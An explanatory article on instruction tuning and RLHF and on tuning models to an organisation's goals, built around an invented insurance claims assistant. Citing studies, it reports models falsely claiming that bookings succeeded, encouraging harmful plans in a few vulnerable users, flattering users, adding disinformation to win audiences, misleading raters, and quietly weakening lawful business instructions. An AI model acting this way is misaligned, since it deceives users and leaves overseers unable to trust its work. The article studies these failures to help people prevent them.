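# Using instruction tuning and human feedback to align a language model with an organisation's goals

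## What instruction tuning and human feedback training are

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for training an existing language model to do what people ask of it. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on pairs of a request and a good reply, making the good reply more probable. RLHF uses people's judgments about which of several replies is better. A second model learns to predict those judgments as a score, and the language model then learns to produce replies that score well. Developers use both methods to turn a raw text predictor into a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Organisations can use them again on a finished model to fit it to their own rules, tasks and aims.

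### What a base model does with a request

The starting point is a base model, which has so far been trained only to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability of the token the writer actually used. Most of the passages come from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Dolma, an open training collection in which 85.3% of the three trillion tokens come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages.

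A model that predicts such text well has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but nothing in its training marks a request as something to answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and went on with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that on a web page may well be part of a list of exercises, but it is useless to the person asking. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios, in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing a user's task safely and effectively.

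A base model often has the ability to do a task even when it fails to do it on request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also tested GPT-3 with an opening of a few worked examples before each request. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best opening. This helped a lot, but people still preferred InstructGPT's replies 71% of the time. Post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, therefore probably works partly by making an existing ability the default, so that users no longer need examples to bring it out.

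### The pipeline, with one request followed through it

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages. One request in their data was to use "serendipity" in a sentence, given its definition as a happy event that happens by chance. Without further training, GPT-3 responded with a new, slightly wrong definition and repeated the instruction to use the word in a sentence, then did this twice more.

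In instruction tuning, people write the kind of reply the model should give to a request. For one request, a contractor wrote a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom, "a fortunate stroke of serendipity". Training then made those words more likely after that request, and did the same for thousands of other pairs of requests and replies. This is enough to produce a model that answers requests, but somebody has to write every reply, and a single good reply doesn't show how bad the alternatives are.

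**Comparisons and a reward model.** Next, the instruction-tuned model writes several replies to the same request. For serendipity, one might use the word well, one might misuse it and one might only define it again. A contractor ranks the replies from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgments, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons. The comparisons are used to train a reward model, which gives any reply a single number. It is trained so that the gap between two replies' numbers matches the odds that a person would prefer one to the other.

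The last stage, **reinforcement learning**, runs without people. The model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, gets a request and writes a reply. The reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm (PPO, in this case) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started as. The distance between them is measured by KL divergence, in units called nats, which shows how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because without it the policy can drift towards replies that score well but aren't good.

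InstructGPT's eventual reply to the serendipity request began by defining the word, although the request had already defined it. It then gave an example about a woman named Lori, who moves to a city and stumbles on the perfect job. The reply was a decent answer, but much longer than the contractor's.

### Where the methods came from

Human feedback training came before instruction tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. The aim was to train for goals that a person can recognise but can't demonstrate or write down as a formula. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned from these choices to score the agent's behaviour, while the agent learned to earn higher scores. With 900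 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the human effort needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. The reward model is needed because it would be impractical for a person to judge every attempt.

The same paper includes an early warning that a learned reward can capture only part of the goal. This happened when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

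Instruction tuning grew out of a different problem, getting a model to do tasks it hadn't been trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues named the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of a review, as plain instructions, using ten different wordings for each dataset. They then held back every dataset of one task type, trained a Google base model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the rest, and tested it on the type they had held back. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples. Training on the same data without instructions gave much worse results on new tasks.

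FLAN's instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, possibly because the training tasks used up the models' capacity. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) described T0, an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about 16 times smaller, so size alone evidently doesn't determine whether instruction tuning helps on unseen tasks. Both papers showed that a model trained to follow some instructions can follow others.

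### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues combined the two lines of work and replaced academic datasets with data from real use. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, but the contractors wrote most of those used for the example replies. The first stage used about 13,000 requests, the comparisons about 33,000 and the reinforcement learning about 31,000.

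In the best-known result, contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where a reply should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much as those who had, so the models had not simply fitted the tastes of the people who trained them. The training took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

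Some of the gain came from InstructGPT following instructions more closely, including harmful ones. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but far more toxic text when instructed to be biased and offensive.

The training also lowered the models' scores on several public benchmarks below the base model's, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". To remedy this, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in during the reinforcement learning. Increasing the KL penalty instead did not work, even at a hundred times its normal strength. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt.

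| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | With reinforcement learning | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending (% right) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

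The remedy recovered most of the loss on two of these tests and more than all of it on HellaSwag. It recovered very little on DROP, although the final model came within two points of GPT-3 when the prompt included worked examples. Most of the fall on DROP also appears in the model that had only instruction tuning, so the tax can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

### How pipelines have changed by 2026

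The basic process is the same, but the source of the score has changed a good deal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward now in use: human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. For open-ended work, developers use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria. Another AI model judges the reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those judgments.

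Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace rubric-guided training back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which an AI model gives the feedback by applying written principles. They like that rubrics let people read why a reply received its score, which they can't do with only a single number from a reward model. They also warn that rubrics can be ambiguous, like any prose, and that a model can exploit their wording during training.

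*Rubricon* (2026), for example, describes training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on 1,204 health questions with machine-written rubrics as the reward. On 500 other questions, graded against rubrics written by human experts, the model scored higher at every checkpoint than a copy trained on rubrics from a rival method. However, the same AI model judged the answers in both training and the final test, so the test would not reveal any errors that the judge consistently overlooks.

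A score may now come from a reward model, a rubric or a test program, all of which can be called "graders". A grader's score is a proxy, something measurable that training optimises in place of the real goal.

### Training for everyone and training for one organisation

A developer trains a general assistant for the public, and the way it responds reflects the people who wrote and ranked the replies, the staff who instructed them and the customers who sent the requests. An organisation can then train the model further for its own purposes. The result is usually called a fine-tuned model, or tuned model for short. The organisation's goals are narrower than the developer's, because it wants the model to follow its rules, use its categories and handle the tasks its staff or customers bring. Ouyang and colleagues made the same distinction in a footnote, noting that companies commonly tune models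 on human data to do well at a specific use, whereas their own work aimed to align general-purpose models.

The developer starts with a base model, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, much of the tuning for applications starts with models that have already had extensive post-training, and these models can be much harder to change. Organisations also tend to work with less data and computing power than developers. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights fixed.

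The second use rests on the hope that a model taught to follow people in general will readily follow a particular organisation. Some evidence supports this. FLAN and T0 generalised to new types of task. InstructGPT could often follow requests in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it was code. Ouyang and colleagues described their result as alignment to a specific group of people for a specific application, so it seems that an organisation need only replace the forty contractors with its own experts.

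"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also compares InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using customers' requests. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The datasets leaned towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted text written and ideas suggested, so even good instruction data carried over poorly to their requests.

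One larger doubt about this hope concerns over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is only a learned approximation of what people want. An organisation's grader may be an even rougher approximation because it is built from fewer judgments.

Training can also make a model less reliable. It can worsen calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. It can cause forgetting, in which the model loses abilities outside the training task. The alignment tax was an early measured case of this. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly across many unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An organisation that tests a tuned model only on its own tasks could miss both forgetting and emergent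 misalignment.

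## Choosing what the model is trained towards

Before an organisation can train a model towards a goal, it has to express that goal as something a grader can score. "Handle claims well" is too vague for a training algorithm to use directly, so the organisation needs a proxy, such as a list of rules, a file of good replies or last month's customer ratings. Each proxy misses part of the goal.

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant for home insurance claims (the insurer and all its figures are invented). The assistant reads the customer's account and any reports, works out what the policy covers, and either settles the claim or passes it to a human adjuster. The insurer wants it to work fast, pay exactly what is owed under the policy, and follow the rules, including one that every claim above £5,000 must go to an adjuster. In a typical case, a customer with a stained ceiling reports a burst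 pipe, which the policy covers, but the plumber's report describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes.

### Five ways to make the goal measurable

| Proxy | What it captures | What it leaves out | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Duties and limits known in advance, such as the £5,000 limit | Cases nobody foresaw, and how to weigh one rule against another | Legal and compliance staff |
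| Example replies | Tone, format and the way a skilled adjuster applies the policy | How bad a different reply would be | Experienced adjusters, or past claim files |
| Staff comparisons | Judgments that staff can make but can't spell out | Errors that don't show in the reply itself | Adjusters or hired raters |
| Rubrics | Several qualities at once, with a readable reason for each score | Anything missing from the list, and whatever the AI judge misreads | Experts or a language model write them, and another model applies them |
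| Outcome metrics (sales, ratings, engagement, settlement times) | Real effects on the business, in large numbers | Harm that appears later or falls on someone else | Customers and the company's own systems |

The gaps are all examples of what *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as compression. A grader reduces many qualities to one score, so replies that differ in ways that matter can score the same. An adjuster who compares two letters without opening the plumber's report can't tell a careful refusal from a lucky one. A program that checks only the final payment can't tell a guess from a proper reading of the policy when both produce the same sum. Training then moves the model towards whichever high-scoring reply is easiest to produce.

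The proxies also differ greatly in price. Adjusters' time is expensive, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback costs a provider nothing to collect. That makes outcome metrics tempting, which is a reason to examine the evidence on them most closely.

### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

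The claims assistant's speed is easy to measure because the insurer's systems record it automatically. Errors are harder to measure because an audit or a complaint may reveal them only months later, or they may never be found.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks. In a simple form of the model, the employee puts effort t₁ into speed and t₂ into correctness, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The employer pays a₁ for each unit of effort that shows up as speed and a₂ for each unit that shows up as correctness. Moving one unit of effort from correctness to speed makes the work no more tiring and changes the employee's pay by a₁ − a₂. So if a₁ is larger than a₂, the employee puts all their effort into speed. If the employer can't measure correctness, a₂ is zero, and any bonus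 for speed takes effort away from correctness.

The model can therefore explain fixed wages even where good measures of output exist. An employee who does a fair day's work without a bonus has no reason to neglect the parts of the job that nobody measures.

Checking takes time, which is enough to produce the same result even though a language model doesn't get tired. Suppose the claims assistant settles 40% of claims wrongly if it checks nothing, and each check halves that share. A wrong settlement costs the insurer £1,000, and the delay from each check costs £30. The last column shows what a grader would record if audits found only one error in four.

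| Checks per claim | Wrong settlements | Real cost per claim | Cost the grader records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | £400 | £100 |
| 1 | 20% | £230 | £80 |
| 2 | 10% | £160 | £85 |
| 3 | 5% | £140 | £103 |
| 4 | 2.5% | £145 | £126 |

The insurer does best when the assistant makes three checks. Training on speed alone would push the assistant to make none, which would cost the insurer nearly three times as much. Also penalising errors found in audits would help, but the assistant would still stop after one check and get a fifth of its claims wrong.

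Real audits probably don't miss errors at random, so the insurer couldn't repair this by counting each discovered error four times. Customers complain when the insurer pays too little and seldom when it pays too much, so a grader built on complaints would train the assistant to overpay. Giving complaints extra weight would make the overpayment worse.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists who study contracts think no contract can provide for every circumstance, so the insurer probably can't close all such holes by writing everything down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this point to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), comparing a reward to an incomplete contract because even a careful designer will leave things out. Law, custom and shared expectations fill the gaps in contracts between people, so a new adjuster whose contract mentions only speed still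 knows not to invent a plumber's report. A model has that background only to the extent that earlier training supplied it, and further training on a narrow reward can work against it.

Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, extend the comparison to organisations that adopt a language model, treating the organisation as a principal (the party that delegates) and the model as its agent. The organisation can't see the model's characteristics before adoption, so it should screen candidates with benchmarks and adversarial tests and read the developer's documentation. Once it has adopted a model, it should monitor outputs and set incentives well, because it can't see everything the model does. Kaltenpoth and Müller draw this framework from existing literature and don't test whether organisations that follow it do better.

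One of their examples shows how hard the last piece of advice is to follow. Project managers under a deadline may deliver poor software on time, and the suggested remedy is a bonus tied to user satisfaction. For language models, however, user satisfaction has been one of the least reliable proxies.

A training reward also differs from an employee's bonus because it changes the model itself. The model keeps its new behaviour after the scoring stops, whereas a bonus pays an employee to act differently only while it lasts.

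### Training on sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model is rewarded for success with an audience. The three tasks were writing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages.

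El and Zou trained two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using LoRA. One method trained the model on whichever message most of the audience chose. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts. They then used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check for faults such as claims that the product description didn't support. The results below are for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

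| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
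| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the faults still became more common in most cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention that material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so the model was not penalised for the false claim.

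The size of the effect varied by model and task. Llama's sales misrepresentation rose 14% in relative terms, but this is only about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the check for misrepresentation three times, and in two of those runs the rates before and after training were identical. Training barely increased how often Qwen's sales pitches won. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled in every run, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

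With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again on average, by 18% and 19% in relative terms. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise some invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. An insurer's customers often can't, since few know what their policy says about slow leaks.

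### Training on users' ratings

A rating after each conversation seems safer than a sales figure, because users report directly whether the assistant helped. Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training on such ratings, again with simulated users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals. The settings were therapy-like talk, booking travel, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

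The booking setting is the closest to claims handling. The assistant called a booking tool, which returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate an honest report of the error badly. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the user should travel at all. An insurer's assistant could similarly raise its ratings by falsely telling customers that a payment is on its way.

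In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while it treated everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, this model looked no different from the original. An average rating, or a random sample of a few dozen conversations, could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of customers.

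All of this rests on feedback that a model generated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used feedback from real users of Meta's chatbot, who attach a heart emoji to about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested three versions of the model with real users, using at least a million prompts for each.

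| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the model learned to end conversations. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the heavier weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. If a claims assistant misses a follow-up question, the result can be a wrong settlement. Han and colleagues explain the lost helpfulness much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would, by arguing that training has a limited budget, so whatever is used for one objective is unavailable for the others.

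The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

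Before release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, began a rollback on 28 April, and later called the release "the wrong call". The update also changed memory and training data, so we can't tell how much of the fault came from the user ratings used in training. But the episode does show that a fault these ratings help to cause can get through user testing, because the users who tried the model judged it by much the same standard as the training had.

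### Why comparisons can favour agreement

Staff comparisons may also have this problem, even though the rater isn't the customer. Sycophancy predates the GPT-4o update, and researchers had long suspected that ordinary preference data contributes to it. Work published in 2026 has made that suspicion more precise but also weakened it somewhat.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree with more errors. For gentle training, their result comes to this:

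change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user's mistake, and β is how strongly training pushes the model. Δ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. Agreement rises if Δ is positive and falls if Δ is negative. The middle term is largest when the model agrees with the mistake half the time. It is about thirteen times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.02, so the agreement rate hardly changes for a model that already corrects the mistake almost every time. This suggests a particular risk for organisations, because a general assistant gives inconsistent answers about their own rules. Training is unlikely to make the claims assistant agree that water flows uphill, but it might well make it agree that slow leaks count as burst pipes.

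Shapira and colleagues then measured Δ in publicly available reward models. For each question where a user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of many replies, agreement with errors rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Human feedback had therefore taught these reward models to favour correction on most of the questions.

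In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

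The datasets disagreed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, so their results don't show how much sycophancy each would produce. Still, the choice of who compares the replies and what instructions they get evidently matters a great deal.

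That finding is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can remove the bias because raters inevitably mistake agreement for quality. More data of the same kind may not help, but different raters and a different protocol apparently can. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a rater's own state can also distort comparisons, regardless of what the reply contains, and that training can amplify this bias in the same way.

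Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the reply that repeats it, and that this is most likely when the rater also wrote the request. If they are right, the adjuster who writes a test request should not also judge the replies, which would be an easy change for an organisation to make. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture yet.

Rubrics can also train a model to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write rubrics for twenty pleasant-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. The one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small Llama model on these rubrics, and other copies on rubrics for the opposite values. The first group wrongly agreed with users in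 39.9% of tests, the second in 36.9%, and a copy trained with a neutral judge in 37.9%. The gap between the first two groups was 0.3 points after ten training steps and was still growing at the thousandth. Three points is a small difference, and rubrics for twenty randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. But an insurer that asks for "empathy" can read the rubric before training starts and look for lines like the one above.

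Some sycophancy does not come from the organisation's training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 general assistants and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before the question raised wrongful agreement by 7 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A claims assistant that is given the customer's profile before the question could therefore look sycophantic even if it was trained with a sound reward.

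### How far mixed rewards, prohibitions and experts help

Sensible developers combine several rewards, forbid certain actions outright and ask experts to judge the model's behaviour, rather than training on one crude number. Each of these methods helps to some extent.

The best evidence for mixing is the Meta experiment. At a weight of 0.1, Love reactions rose by almost 10% while helpfulness fell by 4%, and Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes. At 0.3 the trade-off was much worse, although the weights on helpfulness and safety hadn't changed. So a mixture can work, but finding the right weights requires trying several and reading the replies. This fits OpenAI's experience, where the main reward had restrained sycophancy until other signals diluted it.

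A mixture also has a weakness that no choice of weights removes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that if completing a task carries any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh a rule of conduct. Suppose the insurer deducts 10 points for breaking the £5,000 rule and awards points for speed in proportion to the size of the claim. On a large enough claim, the model would gain more points for speed than it lost by breaking the rule.

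A prohibition avoids this because nothing can outweigh it. The drawback, Brennan and colleagues note, is that experience can't correct a mistaken prohibition. Their results come from theory and small neural networks and may not apply to language models. The insurer can also enforce some rules without relying on training. For example, its payment system can block any transfer above £5,000 that lacks an adjuster's approval.

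Prohibitions have worked less well for rules that depend on judgment. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini review the training conversations and remove harmful ones, which often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for GPT-4o mini to detect. Mixing in general safety data worked worse. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set, the model in the therapy setting kept most of its harmful behaviour, although its scores on standard safety tests improved.

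The case for expert raters is plausible but has had little testing. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong when the measurements showed no problem. Williams and colleagues say that a model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its tricks to that person as it can to a user. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters on factual and coding questions. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on expert and lay judgments. An insurer would need the results of such a comparison before paying for adjusters' time.

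### What speaks for each proxy

Written rules suit requirements that the insurer can state in advance and would never compromise on. They are easy to change, and a program can check some of them exactly. Gaps in the rules matter less when the model is allowed to pass unforeseen cases to a person, which is how employers usually deal with gaps in contracts.

Example replies are probably the best way to start teaching a model the skills of the job. An experienced adjuster's letter turning down a claim for a slow leak shows how to refuse politely, which clause to cite and what to offer instead, and no single rule or rating conveys all of that. Past claim files are riskier than newly written examples because they also contain the staff's habitual errors and shortcuts.

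Paying adjusters to compare letters is worthwhile when they agree on which is better but can't say why. They should have the plumber's report and the policy when they compare, and the insurer should include plenty of cases where the customer is wrong. Otherwise the insurer can't tell from the data whether it is rewarding the model for being right or for agreeing with the customer.

Rubrics are a good choice when a correct reply has several parts that an expert can list, such as the right clause, the right sum and a clear reason. A rubric for checking whether the reply matches the plumber's report is much safer than one for judging whether the customer would feel supported.

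Outcome metrics are the only one of the five proxies that measures what happens after the reply. Most of the problems described above began when these metrics became the reward, but they can be very useful for evaluating a model. Han and colleagues predicted Love reactions for ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly to win those reactions, and the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the reactions users actually gave. The insurer can likewise track settlement times, complaints and ratings for every version of its assistant, and investigate any changes, without training on any of these metrics.

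## Deciding whether to train or only to write instructions

Before training anything, the insurer can write its rules into a general assistant's system prompt, a block of text the model receives before every conversation. It can supply its documents through retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that look relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. When the customer with the stained ceiling gets in touch, the system prompt gives the model the £5,000 rule, and retrieval adds the plumber's report and the policy's clause on slow leaks.

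Neither step changes the model's parameters. If a lawyer corrects a rule, the assistant can use the new wording in its next conversation. Changing a rule in a tuned model takes new examples, another training run and another round of tests. But a model follows a system prompt only because its developer trained it to, and the insurer has to find out which instructions the model follows reliably.

### How a model learns whose instructions count

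A claims conversation contains text from the insurer, the customer and perhaps a plumber, who sometimes want different things. Markers in the input identify the source of each piece of text, but they don't make the model prefer one source to another. Developers teach that preference in post-training by including conversations with conflicting instructions and making the reply that obeys the higher-ranking party more likely.

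OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the order: OpenAI sets the outer limits, the organisation that builds an application directs the model within them, and the user directs it within the limits set by both. When two instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. A customer who tells the claims assistant to forget the £5,000 limit should therefore fail, and so should an insurer that tells it to break one of OpenAI's safety rules.

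OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking of its rules "fundamentally unchanged". He writes that only the Spec itself can contain rules of the highest rank. Principles that a user can explicitly override rank lower, and guidelines that give way to hints in the context rank below those. The revision moved the principle on controlling and reporting the side effects of the model's actions from the top rank to the rank that users can override. An insurer whose assistant makes payments should probably write its own rule about side effects instead of relying on OpenAI's default.

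Under the revised Spec, a model should also use judgment. It should neither follow instructions only literally nor "privately" decide what somebody really wants. It may point out a problem or ask a question, but the person decides. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

### Which written rules hold

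Models have become good at following written procedures. The benchmark tau-bench gives a model a customer service rulebook, tools that change a company's database, and a simulated customer. The model passes a task if the database ends up in the right state. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks. It passed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 passed 98.7% of the telecom tasks and 82% of the retail tasks in the successor benchmark, tau2-bench. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

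Models have followed prohibitions much less reliably. *COMPASS* (2026) tested seven models on company lists of allowed and forbidden requests, using 5,920 questions across eight business scenarios. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13–40% of forbidden requests that were designed to get past the rules. This is probably because companies often forbid things that are harmless in themselves, such as recommending a competitor. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse these requests, and training to be helpful encourages it to answer them.

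An older benchmark from Salesforce, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), found a similar weakness in sales and customer service tasks. The best models of the time completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35% of those that took several. They almost never treated confidential information as confidential. Stating in the prompt that some information was confidential helped, but often made them worse at the task. The success rates are out of date, but whenever the insurer adds a prohibition, it should still check whether the model gets worse at its task.

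A model can also put its own judgment ahead of a perfectly lawful instruction. In December 2026, AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested 15 models on 145 business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a staff policy. He counted how often a model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest were Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. The gap was widest in areas where a cautious writer might want to soften the text:

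| Business area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources, harder requests | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
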